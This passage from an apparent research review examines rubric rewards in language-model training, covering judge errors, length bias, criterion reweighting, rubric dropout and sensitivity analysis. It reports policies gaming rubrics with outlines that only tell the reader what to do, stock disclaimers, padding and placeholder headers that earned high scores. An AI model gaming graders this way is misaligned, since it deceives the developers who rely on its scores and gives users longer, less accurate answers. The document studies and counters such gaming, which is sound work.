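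The same judge then regraded the flagged answers, with new instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text. The baseline's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A program also checked the quotations, but nearly all of the drop came from the new instructions, so the judge could evidently detect the trick once its prompt described it. Before the regrading, all eight answers had received full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric provided no training signal on those prompts.

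The paper's method replaces imitation of finished answers with word-by-word guidance on the policy's own drafts. Regrading barely changed its score, from 0.894 to 0.889. But the judge regraded only flagged answers, which were 1.7% of the total, so gaming that didn't use the expected phrases would have gone unnoticed. In a fairer comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded every answer in a fixed test set with similar instructions. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the new method scored 0.735 and the baseline 0.682. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.829 and 0.815. The new method's advantage is much smaller in this comparison, so the collapse to 0.404 may depend on the model, the judge or the length of training.

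In another run, the larger model was not told to maximise the score, and it gamed the rubric differently. It began to write outlines of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the effects on performance, but did neither itself. The judge gave it 30 points out of 30. After 896 updates, a search for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of the answers, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The search can also flag legitimate step-by-step advice, so the regraded score is better evidence than the share of answers flagged.

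### Accurate verdicts and worse answers

A strong judge prevents much of this, but it can't correct a rubric that rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and compared it with the original on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

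| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The overall rating still fell more after training with the weak judge than with the strong one. In medicine, it fell by 2.3 points with the weak judge and by about 1 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.7 and 0.3 points, respectively.

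These "rubric-free" ratings still used a partial rubric, because the prompt defined five qualities, two of which (conciseness and relevance) directly penalise padding. The prompt also included an instruction to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Most readers would probably agree with that instruction, but it biases the comparison against the trained model, and a panel of doctors would have been a better test. The drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on a preference for short answers.

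The same two models showed a milder version of this pattern on HealthBench prompts. The trained model had a higher HealthBench score (0.308 against 0.212) but a lower overall rating without the rubric (4.41 against 4.64). An outside benchmark is therefore a poor check on gaming if its rubrics share the same blind spots. A likely reason the ratings dropped less is that training lengthened the answers less on these prompts, by a factor of 1.7 rather than 2.8. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder effect to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but these can't explain the smaller drop in ratings, because the policy didn't train on them and the panel rated the answers without them.

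*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) gives a more extreme example of a bad rubric. Its questions can't be settled with the available evidence, so an honest answer has to say so. Under one generated rubric, an answer that asserted a probability of 0.0% scored 64 points more than the honest one. An attacking model wrote the false answer deliberately, so the case shows that a rubric can reward such an answer, but not that training would produce one.

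### Rewarding what is there

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from what rubrics reward. A presence-based criterion rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. An absence-based criterion rewards it for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented rule. When a language model classified 12,956 medical criteria, presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria carried 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

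| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Presence:* makes a specific claim | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| *Presence:* lists required items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| *Presence:* style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| *Presence:* safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| *Presence:* mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
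| *Absence:* avoids something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| *Absence:* makes no false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Criteria for safety disclaimers had 8.4% of the weight but accounted for more than a fifth of the total gain. They are among the easiest to meet, since one stock sentence works for many prompts.

If a rubric has only presence-based criteria, adding text to an answer never lowers its score, even with a perfect judge, because new text can meet another criterion but can't undo one already met. A required claim has to be correct to earn its points, but the rubric doesn't penalize false claims elsewhere in the answer. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could mislead.

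Some rubrics also deliberately give brevity little weight. Gunjal and colleagues told their rubric-writing model to make conciseness an "Optional" criterion and include it only where brevity is valued. An important criterion is worth more than twice as much as an optional one, so an answer that adds one important point scores higher even if it loses the credit for conciseness.

Over the medical run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, with more factual claims and more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues subtracted each prompt's average from its results at eight stages of training, so that hard prompts wouldn't distort the comparison. Meeting presence-based criteria then correlated with length at 0.53, with the number of claims at 0.44 and with the number of false claims at 0.20. It had almost no correlation (−0.01) with the share of claims that were false. Longer answers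 seem to contain more errors mainly because they contain more claims. At a constant error rate, an answer with ten claims, one of them false, would have about three false claims if it grew to 28 claims.

This evidence is correlational. Length, claims and presence-based scores all rose during training, and subtracting each prompt's average does not remove the effect of time. They would therefore correlate even if none of them caused another. Absence-based scores hardly changed, so they could not correlate much with length. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setting only once and did not test whether changing a rubric's balance changes the answers.

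The ProRubric runs that added a criterion for focus and fit, described earlier, come closer to a causal test. A more direct test would raise the share of weight on absence-based criteria from 9% to perhaps 30%, repeat the training several times, and compare the answers without using a rubric.

### Correcting scores for length

Longer answers can raise rubric scores even without training. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical questions. The median length rose from 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen3.8-Max, and both models' scores rose too. A request for detail also changes what a model writes about, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the rise came from length alone.

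The benchmark's paper used these results to estimate how fast scores rise with length, then adjusted the scores of ten models. Because the estimate came from only two of the ten, the paper treats the adjusted scores as a sensitivity check and doesn't claim to have removed the effect of length.

HealthBench Professional, a 2026 OpenAI benchmark of 525 tasks from real clinicians' conversations, also has a length adjustment. *InclusionMed* (2026), which compares medical benchmarks, applies this adjustment to each graded answer before averaging and limits only the final average to the normal score range.

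Adjusting for length can change a score substantially. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model that the Korean company NAVER trained partly on rubric rewards. Without its thinking mode, the model scored 41.87 on HealthBench Hard, a more difficult part of HealthBench. This was the highest unadjusted score among the models compared in that mode, including proprietary ones. Adjusting for length lowers it to 25.25 and changes the ranking. The original model's score of 22.95 is also unadjusted, so comparing it with 41.87 doesn't show how much better the trained model is at the same length.

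Suppose an adjustment of this kind takes off 2 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. An answer of 4,000 characters that earned 60 points ends up with 52, the same as a 2,000-character answer that earned 52. Adding another 500 characters still raises the score if they earn more than 2 points, whether or not the reader needs them. The adjustment therefore discourages padding only when it earns little. It also penalizes useful explanations at the same rate as stock disclaimers. In the ProRubric study, limiting the length of answers during training also did little for appropriateness.

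### When is a longer answer better?

Short answers can leave out important information. *MDIA* (2026) tested a multi-agent system on HealthBench Professional, and the system's answers of under 2,000 characters scored worst because they dropped key content. In the medical experiment, the rise in completeness was probably a real benefit, since the panel saw it without the rubric, but it came with more errors and less focus.

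Rubric training doesn't always lengthen answers. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on prompts from AdvancedIF, and the average answer shrank by 33%, from 1,097 to 733 tokens, while the rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. Many AdvancedIF prompts limit length, format or content, so an answer can fail a criterion by being too long. The paper used the same 81 prompts to choose the best version of the model and to score it, so the rise in score may be somewhat inflated.

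In *Health-SCORE* (2026), health answers became shorter, from 683 tokens for the original model to 364 after training on the paper's rubrics and 425 after training on human-written ones. The paper warns that short answers don't rule out shortcuts. A model can shorten an answer by claiming in one line to have covered everything instead of covering it, or by giving a stock referral to a doctor instead of advice.

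Length suggests gaming more strongly when the extra text earns points without helping the reader. An answer about taking ibuprofen with warfarin is better if it includes the signs of internal bleeding, which the user may need, even if no criterion mentions them. Adding a history of ibuprofen and five reminders to see a doctor makes the answer worse, even if the rubric rewards each one. The right length also depends on the user. A clinician comparing treatments may want 6,000 characters, while a parent whose baby has a fever needs to know quickly whether to go to hospital. A fixed penalty per character can't suit both, but rubric writers can specify how much detail the user needs in a criterion for each prompt.

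## Should the weights change during training?

A fixed rubric rewards the same things at every update. Once a policy has learned a stock sentence that satisfies a criterion, the sentence keeps earning points for the rest of training. And once every answer meets a criterion, that criterion no longer distinguishes them, whatever its weight. Some researchers have tried moving weight towards criteria that the policy still fails or that still separate its answers. Others have tried leaving out a random part of the rubric at each update, so that no trick earns points every time.

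Rewards usually stop varying because the judge passes nearly everything. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) alternates between training a policy and training the model that writes its rubrics. When all the answers in a group got the same reward, that reward was 0.8 or more in 95.5% of cases and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%.

### Giving more weight to what is still missing

Huang and colleagues call their method Focal Reward. It starts from the author's weight $w_k$ for each criterion and calculates a new one:

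$$w'_k \;\propto\; w_k\,(1-P_k)^{\gamma}$$

$P_k$ is the group's average score on the criterion as a fraction of the maximum, with higher-reward answers counting for more. The remaining headroom is $1-P_k$, and the experiments set $\gamma$ to 2. (The full formula adds a small constant to the headroom.) The method then rescales the weights so that their total stays the same. Here is the calculation for the chest-pain rubric, with invented values of $P_k$:

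| Criterion | Author's weight | $P_k$ | Headroom squared | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance | 5 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Stop exercising | 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.61 |
| Ask about duration | 2 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 6.15 |

An answer with full marks for duration and none for the ambulance now beats one with the opposite scores. The method recalculates the weights for every group, so the ambulance criterion regains weight if the policy's answers start to omit the ambulance. But one low-scoring answer that omits it changes $P_k$ very little.

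Huang and colleagues compared Focal Reward with fixed rules, including the equal weights and GPT-4o weights described earlier. The better of its two versions beat the best fixed rule by an average of 2.19 points with Qwen2.5-7B, 1.38 with Qwen3-8B and 2.50 with Qwen3-30B-A3B. These gains are larger than the difference of under 1 point between the two sets of fixed weights. More than half of the 2.50-point gain came from one of the six benchmarks, Arena-Hard, where the score rose from 80.2 to 88.7. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, is harder to game because it has an answer key and needs no judge. Scores on it rose by 0.9 to 1.1 points, or about two questions.

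### Smaller changes to the weights

POW3R, the method of Tyagi and colleagues, multiplies each human weight by a factor that depends on how much the verdicts vary within the group. It favours criteria that some answers meet and others don't, whereas Focal Reward gives the largest boost to criteria that no answer meets, because they have the most headroom. By default, POW3R's factor stays between 0.67 and 1.5. In the chest-pain rubric, the ambulance criterion's weight could therefore fall no lower than 3.35 and the duration criterion's weight could rise no higher than 3, so their order would not change.

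Tyagi and colleagues report that POW3R beat fixed weights in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer updates. The comparisons used the average rubric reward and the share of prompts on which an answer met every required criterion. Both measures come from the rubric, so they show that the policy learned to satisfy it faster, but not necessarily to write better answers.

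Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, change the weights only at the end of each training stage. A criterion written for one prompt provides too few errors to guide its weight, so they pool similar criteria into groups. Part of the grouping is by severity, which has four classes from "nice-to-have" to contraindications. With $\omega_h$ for the base weight of severity class $h$, the rule is

$$w_k = \omega_h\, e^{\tau_g}, \qquad \tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + \eta\,(L_g - \bar L)$$

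Here $L_g$ is the failure rate in group $g$, $\bar L$ is the average failure rate, and $\eta$ is the step size. If a group's failure rate is 60%, the average is 40% and $\eta$ is 0.5, the group's weight rises by about 10%. Further limits keep the severity classes in order, so a minor criterion that the policy often misses can't outweigh an essential one.

Fan and Yoon had good reason to take the failure rates from a separate grading pass rather than from the training reward. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit, deleted everything that satisfied a given criterion, and had the judges grade them again. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases it had credited before, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. If the weights were based on verdicts like these, a criterion the policy had never met could lose weight because the judge marked it as satisfied.

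With Qwen3-4B, MetaRubric raised accuracy on HealthBench-Hard from 10.56 under ordinary GRPO to 13.02. But Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation, reached 13.28 without MetaRubric's changes. MetaRubric also rewords criteria, checks answers for evidence and adds a second reward, so its total gain is weak evidence about the effect of changing the weights. Freezing both the weights and the wording lowered the score by 3.17 points on HealthBench-Hard and 4.40 on a benchmark of dental X-rays. The wording mattered more on HealthBench-Hard and the weights mattered more on the dental benchmark, but each setting had only one training run.

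### Scaling each reward before adding

Ordinary GRPO adds up the scores and then standardises the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead standardises each reward separately within the group, applies the weights, adds the results, and standardises again over the whole batch of prompts.

Suppose a group has two answers and two requirements, each with a yes-or-no reward, and the first answer meets neither requirement. GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the second answer meets one requirement or both. Before its final batch step, GDPO gives ±0.71 if the second answer meets one and ±1.41 if it meets both, so an answer that meets both is reinforced more strongly.

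*V-Rubrics* rescales the scores for each criterion so that all criteria have the same variance. It also limits each criterion's advantage to the text up to the supporting sentence, if the judge cites one.

Giving every criterion equal variance can amplify the judge's mistakes, as equalising the judge's gains did earlier. If seven of eight answers pass a criterion, the one that fails gets a penalty about 2.6 times as large as it would if half the group had failed, even if the judge failed it by mistake. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of GDPO, which gives small random differences in a reward the model has nearly mastered the same scale as real differences in another.

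Stage-aware weighting makes each reward's weight proportional to its standard deviation divided by its mean over the batch. For a yes-or-no criterion that a fraction $p$ of answers meet, this ratio is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. It equals 3 when 10% of answers meet the criterion and 0.33 when 90% do, so the criterion that fewer answers meet gets nine times the weight. Adding the method to GRPO or GDPO raised overall accuracy on a tool-use benchmark by only 0.1 to 1.0 points.

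Liu and colleagues had better results with GDPO itself, including up to 6.3% higher accuracy than GRPO on AIME, a mathematics competition. Their experiments combined only two or three rewards, such as accuracy and length, so they don't show how the method would do with 30 criteria and a fallible judge. Liu and colleagues also found that raising the weight of a hard reward often failed when another reward was much easier to earn. Counting the easier reward only when the harder one reached a threshold, a gate like those discussed earlier, worked better.

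### Estimating quality instead of adding points

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the weighted sum with a model from educational testing. It treats each criterion like an exam question, and the probability that answer $i$ meets criterion $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \Phi\big(a_j\,(z_i - b_j)\big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the answer's overall quality, $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty, and $a_j$ is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the value of $z_i$ that best explains the answer's verdicts, given a prior that favours values near zero. A small network predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the text of the prompt and criterion, and learns from new verdicts during training.

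Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, equal discrimination of 1, and a prior variance of 1. An answer that meets only the easiest criterion scores −0.34, and one that meets only the hardest scores −0.25. Equal weights would give both answers the same score.

This reward does not use the author's weights, which makes sense only if all the criteria measure one underlying quality, as the method assumes. In the warfarin rubric, the five referral lines could look like strong evidence of quality because they agree, while the bleeding warning looks like an exception.

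Averaged over four datasets, Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more criteria when trained with the method than with fixed weights. For two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. The method led to shorter answers in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, which is encouraging because rubric training often leads to padding. But when Yazdani and colleagues simulated a judge that was more lenient towards longer answers, the plain share of criteria met gave slightly more accurate advantages than the method did.

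The method can also save money by estimating which criteria would reveal the most about the current answers and sending only those to the judge. A model trained with half the criteria judged scored within 0.1 points of one trained with fixed weights and the full rubric.

### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* removes a random fraction $f$ of a prompt's criteria at each update instead of reweighting them. It keeps at least three criteria and calculates the usual weighted score from those that remain. It grades all 16 answers to the prompt on the same subset, because scores based on different criteria would not be comparable. Each update draws a new subset, and evaluation always uses the full rubric.

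The study trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics that averaged 27 to 30 criteria. GPT-4o-mini provided the training reward. Every 20 updates, GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to prompts from other benchmarks. The reference judge costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so using it for every training answer would be expensive.

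Without dropout, the 8B medical model's reference score peaked at 31.2% near update 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. By update 600, the training judge passed 87.7% of the criteria and the reference judge only 48.7%. The science model's reference score fell by over 21 points from its peak. Its answers late in training were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

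These are the average reference scores between updates 400 and 600, in percent:

| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

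Criterion dropout raised the score in 11 of 12 settings, by up to 7 points in science and 3 in medicine. The exception was the smallest medical model, which showed no gain with half the criteria dropped. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the 8B medical model score 0.5 points lower than with no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

The 3-point gain in medicine disappeared in a second 4B run with the same settings, which scored 23.1, just below the model without dropout. Most of the other results come from single runs, so differences of 1 or 2 points may be due to chance. The gains of 5 points or more in science are much more convincing.

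Dropout mostly slowed the decline and raised the peak only a little. In science, the 8B model peaked at 67.5 without dropout and at 69.4 and 69.8 with it, and the two dropout runs then fell by 18.0 and 16.4 points. A developer who checked the reference score regularly could have stopped the run without dropout near its peak, about 10 points above the best late average with dropout. Picking the best checkpoint slightly inflates that gap. Dropout is therefore most useful when developers can't tell when to stop training.

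The study offers a possible explanation, which it presents as motivation rather than an established cause. On average, dropout shrinks every answer's lead over the group by the same factor, $1-f$, which standardisation removes, but it also affects how reliable each lead is. Suppose one answer leads a rival by 5 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of five criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, the first lead vanishes half the time and the second only 3% of the time. A trick that satisfies one heavy criterion therefore produces a noisier signal than broad improvement does. However, a padded answer that picks up many easy points would also have a steady lead.

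### Dropping near-duplicates together

Repeated criteria weaken dropout, because removing one copy leaves the others in place. If a requirement appears $r$ times and each copy is dropped independently with probability $f$, the whole requirement disappears with probability $f^r$. The warfarin rubric has five referral lines, so with $f = 0.5$ that probability is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A stock referral would then earn some reward at about 97% of updates.

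Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a unit, so the referral requirement disappears with probability $f$, or half the time. A text-similarity program forms the groups before training. Block Dropout raised late reference scores by 1.5 to 2.2 points in science and 0.8 to 2.8 points in medicine compared with ordinary dropout.

The 2.8-point advantage comes from the 4B medical model, which had two runs of each kind. The later runs scored 25.9 with blocks and 23.1 with ordinary dropout, but the earlier runs scored 25.1 with blocks and 26.2 with ordinary dropout. Averaged over both pairs, the advantage of blocks is about 0.9 points.

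### Why does POW3R help in some studies and not in others?

*Rubric Dropout* also tested POW3R on the 8B medical model. POW3R's late reference score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for fixed weights, and it scored lower at every matching checkpoint. However, Yazdani and colleagues found POW3R about 0.9 points better than fixed weights with Qwen3.5-4B, and the POW3R paper reported mostly improvements.

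The choice of judge may explain part of the conflict. Yazdani and colleagues used GPT-5.5, while *Rubric Dropout* trained against the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. A criterion can separate answers because some are better or because some fool the judge, and POW3R gives it more weight either way. With a weak judge, this could speed up gaming, as *Rubric Dropout* suggests. POW3R also had the highest rate of false credit in that study, at 42.2% of criteria compared with 40.4% for fixed weights.

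The favourable results mainly concern how well answers satisfy rubrics like those used in training, while the unfavourable one comes from a different benchmark and a stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* also left out two of POW3R's safeguards. One balances weight within categories of criteria, which the *Rubric Dropout* dataset didn't label, and the other smooths the factors over time. The 1.2-point loss is smaller than the 3.1-point gap between the two identical 4B dropout runs, so it is weak evidence that POW3R does harm.

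### Changing the criteria instead

When every answer gets the same verdict on a criterion, changing its weight can't help separate them, but adding a stricter criterion can. If all the answers meet a criterion, *RuACT* uses a language model to write finer ones on the same subject. It keeps up to three that some answers meet and others fail, and splits the original criterion's weight among them. For example, if every answer recommends an ambulance, a new criterion might require the advice in the first sentence. This separates clear answers from those that give the advice later, without giving emergency care more weight overall.

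*LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) adds criteria more cautiously. Its model compares two answers and looks for concrete failures that it can verify from the text. It adds a criterion only if the existing rubric catches none of those failures and gives the two answers the same verdicts.

MetaRubric rewords criteria in response to the policy's mistakes. In one of its examples, an answer can get credit under the criterion "considers the patient's location" for noting that guidelines differ by region, although the criterion's writer wanted the model to ask where the patient lives. The method accepts a new wording only if it brings the judge's verdicts closer to a panel's on held-out answers and a separate review finds the meaning unchanged. Without such checks, the rubric could gradually come to reward whatever the policy already writes.

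A developer can also look for loopholes before training begins. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write an answer that gets full marks but has a serious defect. If a second judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. They keep the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds and stops early after three without a change.

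The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. Most of the gain depended on writing actual bad answers, since accuracy was only 71.7% when the model described possible defects without writing an answer that had them. The rubrics grew only from an average of 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

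Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three models on the repaired rubrics. The models led in 13 of 15 comparisons, but by only 0.1 to 1.6 points over the best rival. They led on every score that corrected for length or style, which suggests that the gains didn't come from padding. Repair takes many model calls per prompt, and the attacker can find only the tricks it tries. But the rubric stays fixed during training, and people can read it beforehand.

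### The cost of moving weights

The same problem arises when an index changes its formula. After the Human Development Index did so in 2010, anyone comparing a country's scores from before and after the change had to recalculate one of them first.

The same happens when the weights change during training. In the Focal Reward example, an answer might score 1.0 for the ambulance advice, 0.5 for the advice to stop exercising and 0.2 for asking about duration. It would earn 6.9 points out of 10 under the author's weights, but only 3.3 under the new ones. The reward curve could therefore fall even while the policy improves.

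GRPO can tolerate changing weights because it compares answers only within a group, and all of them face the same weights. But they make progress harder to track. Anyone tracking it can save the judge's verdicts and recalculate every score with the author's weights. That doesn't work if the criteria themselves change, because the judge has to grade the old answers again. MetaRubric revised 45.2% of its HealthBench criteria at least once, so this could mean a lot of regrading.

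The rubric author's stated priorities are harder to recover once the weights change. Giving the ambulance criterion 5 points and the duration question 2 is a value judgment, and Focal Reward can reverse it without anyone's approval. MetaRubric's severity order and POW3R's limits partly protect these priorities. Dropout protects them better because every criterion keeps its relative weight on average, although a single update may ignore the most important one.

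Publishing only the final weights doesn't show which priorities shaped a model whose rubric changed during training. When Fan and Yoon trained a new model on MetaRubric's final rubric alone, it scored 9.04 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 8.83 for the untrained model and 13.02 for the full method. Each training method was run only once, so the exact gap is uncertain, and the full method may have benefited from more than the changing rubric. Still, identifying the priorities that shaped such a model requires a record of the weights and criteria at every stage.

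## How do you test whether a rubric's rankings survive other reasonable weights?

A full record of the weights shows which priorities shaped a model, but not whether other defensible weights would have ranked its answers differently. Index builders have the same problem, and Nardo and colleagues warn that developers can use the subjective choices in an index to manipulate its results. The usual safeguard is to recompute the index many times under different choices and publish the spread of ranks.

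Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment of composite indicators*, proposed using uncertainty analysis and sensitivity analysis together. The first measures how much the ranks vary when the choices vary, and the second identifies which choices cause the variation.

### Recomputing an index many times

The OECD handbook demonstrates both on the Technology Achievement Index, using 23 countries. It starts with a list of five debatable choices:

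- how to scale the indicators
- whether to leave out one of the eight
- whether to combine them with a sum, a geometric mean or pairwise comparisons of countries
- whether to get the weights from budget allocation, from pairwise judgements of importance or from the benefit-of-the-doubt method
- which of 20 experts to take the weights from

A computer then picks one option at random for every choice, recalculates the index and ranks the countries. Repeating this many times (a Monte Carlo analysis) gives each country a range of ranks instead of a single one. To summarise each draw, the handbook uses the average shift from the published ranking, where $M$ is the number of countries:

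$$R_S = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c=1}^{M} \bigl|\text{published rank}_c - \text{new rank}_c\bigr|$$

The average shift was almost three places, and in some draws it reached nine. Countries near the top and bottom mostly stayed there, while those in the middle moved a lot. The handbook concludes that the index would not be a robust measure of technology achievement if experts really disagreed this much about how to build it.

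### Which choice is responsible?

Let $Y$ be the result of interest, such as the average shift, and $X_i$ one of the choices. Sensitivity analysis gives each choice two numbers:

$$S_i = \frac{V\bigl(E[Y \mid X_i]\bigr)}{V(Y)}, \qquad S_{Ti} = \frac{E\bigl[V(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\bigr]}{V(Y)}$$

Here $X_{\sim i}$ means all the choices except $X_i$. The first-order index $S_i$ is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if everyone agreed on choice $i$. It has the same formula as the correlation ratio used earlier to measure a criterion's influence. The total index $S_{Ti}$ is the share that would remain, on average, if everyone agreed on all the other choices. When the choices are independent, any difference between the two indices comes from interactions, in which the effect of one choice depends on another.

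These are the handbook's results for the average shift in rank:

| Choice | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Leaving out an indicator | 0.148 | 0.435 |
| Aggregation | 0.245 | 0.425 |
| Weighting method | 0.038 | 0.327 |
| Expert | 0.068 | 0.402 |

The weighting method accounts for only 4% of the variance by itself, but for 33% when its interactions with other choices are included. The Netherlands, for example, ranks around 6th when scores are aggregated with a geometric mean and weights come from budget allocation, but around 16th when countries are compared in pairs and weights come from pairwise judgements of importance.

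An analyst who changes one choice at a time from the published index never tests combinations of changes. A Joint Research Centre (2010) seminar on sensitivity analysis therefore taught the rule that analysts should vary all the uncertain choices at once.

The two indices also have different uses. If there is time to settle only one disputed choice, the best one to settle is the one with the highest first-order index. An analyst can stop varying a choice only if its total index is close to zero, as it is for scaling here.

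The handbook then repeats the analysis, assuming everyone has agreed to use a sum. The rankings become much more stable, and the weighting method's indices rise to 0.212 and 0.623. These are shares of a smaller total, so weights matter more relative to the other choices, but not necessarily in absolute terms.

### An audit of university rankings

*Higher Education Rankings* (Saisana and D'Hombres, 2008) tested the Shanghai and Times Higher Education rankings on 88 universities that appeared in both. Saisana and D'Hombres used 70 scenarios for each ranking, combining four sets of weights, three aggregation rules and the option of leaving out one of the six indicators. They called a university highly sensitive if the middle 90% of its ranks spanned at least 22 places, a quarter of the list.

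| Result | Times Higher Education | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Universities with low sensitivity (13 places or fewer) | 10 | 31 |
| Medium sensitivity | 19 | 5 |
| High sensitivity | 59 | 52 |
| Median shift under equal weights | 6 places | 2 places |
| Median shift without the most influential indicator | 8 places | 4 places |

Harvard was in the top five in every scenario for both rankings. The University of Michigan, 20th of the 88 in the Shanghai ranking, ranged from 11th to 70th. Yet few universities had a published rank far from their median rank across the scenarios. In the detailed tables, the gap was more than 13 places for 10 universities in the Times ranking and 6 in the Shanghai ranking. (The report's summary gives 26 and 33 without explaining the discrepancy.) A published rank can therefore be close to the median and still be very uncertain.

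In both university rankings, dropping the most influential indicator moved the typical university further than switching to equal weights did. Each ranking has only six indicators, and a rubric with seven criteria is about as short, so a test of its weights should also include dropping each criterion in turn.

*Rickety numbers* (Saisana, d'Hombres and Saltelli, 2011) found that conclusions about single universities and countries were unsound, while comparisons between large regions such as Europe and the United States were more robust. Similarly, a comparison of two models' average scores over thousands of prompts could be more robust than a ranking of single answers, but group-relative training depends on the single answers.

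### The same test on stored verdicts

A developer can adapt this method to a rubric reward without retraining anything. This is an adaptation of what index builders do, not a standard test for rubrics. Some published work comes close. Yazdani and colleagues re-scored stored verdicts using random halves of each rubric and measured how well the two halves agreed on the order of the answers. They also judged the same answers three times to see which pairs changed places. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* re-scores a fixed set of answers with equal weights, official weights and weights learned from labelled data. The adaptation extends this to many random draws, and to scaling and aggregation as well as weights:

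1. Sample several hundred prompts from training and save every answer in each group, with the judge's verdict on every criterion.
2. List the debatable choices. These include the weights, the value of a "partially satisfied" verdict, which criteria to include, and whether to use a sum, groups or a gate.
3. Draw a random option for every choice, and use the same draw for all the answers in a group.
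4. Recalculate the rewards and advantages.
5. Count the pairs of answers that change places and the advantages that change sign. Count new ties separately.
6. Repeat at least 1,000 times, then calculate the sensitivity indices.

Only the first step requires the judge, so the draws take almost no compute. If a pair changes places in 9% of draws, 1,000 draws are enough to estimate that figure to within about 2 percentage points. The handbook's method for the indices takes $n(k+2)$ recalculations for $k$ choices, or 9,000 for seven weights with $n = 1{,}000$.

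### A small example, worked exactly

Suppose a rubric has four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 2 and 1. Answer A meets the first and last, and answer B meets the middle two, so A leads 6 to 5. Let each weight vary independently by up to 20% in either direction, with every value in that range equally likely.

Changing one weight at a time never puts B ahead. The worst single change for A is cutting the first weight from 5 to 4, which ties them at 5 points each. But if all four weights change by the maximum amount in B's favor, A has 4.8 points and B has 6.

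To find how often B wins, start from this worst case and let $v_i$ be how far weight $i$ has moved back across its range, from 0 to 1. Each weight's range is 0.4 times its original value, so B keeps its lead of 1.2 points as long as

$$0.4\,(5v_1 + 3v_2 + 2v_3 + v_4) < 1.2, \quad\text{or}\quad 5v_1 + 3v_2 + 2v_3 + v_4 < 3$$

The probability is the volume of this region inside a four-dimensional unit cube:

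$$P(\text{B wins}) = \frac{3^4 - 2^4 - 1^4}{4!\times 5\times 3\times 2\times 1} = \frac{64}{720} = \frac{4}{45} \approx 8.9\%$$

The two subtracted terms remove the parts where $v_4$ or $v_3$ would exceed 1. The order therefore reverses in about one draw in eleven, although no single change reverses it.

The sensitivity indices show why. Here $Y$ is 1 if B wins and 0 otherwise:

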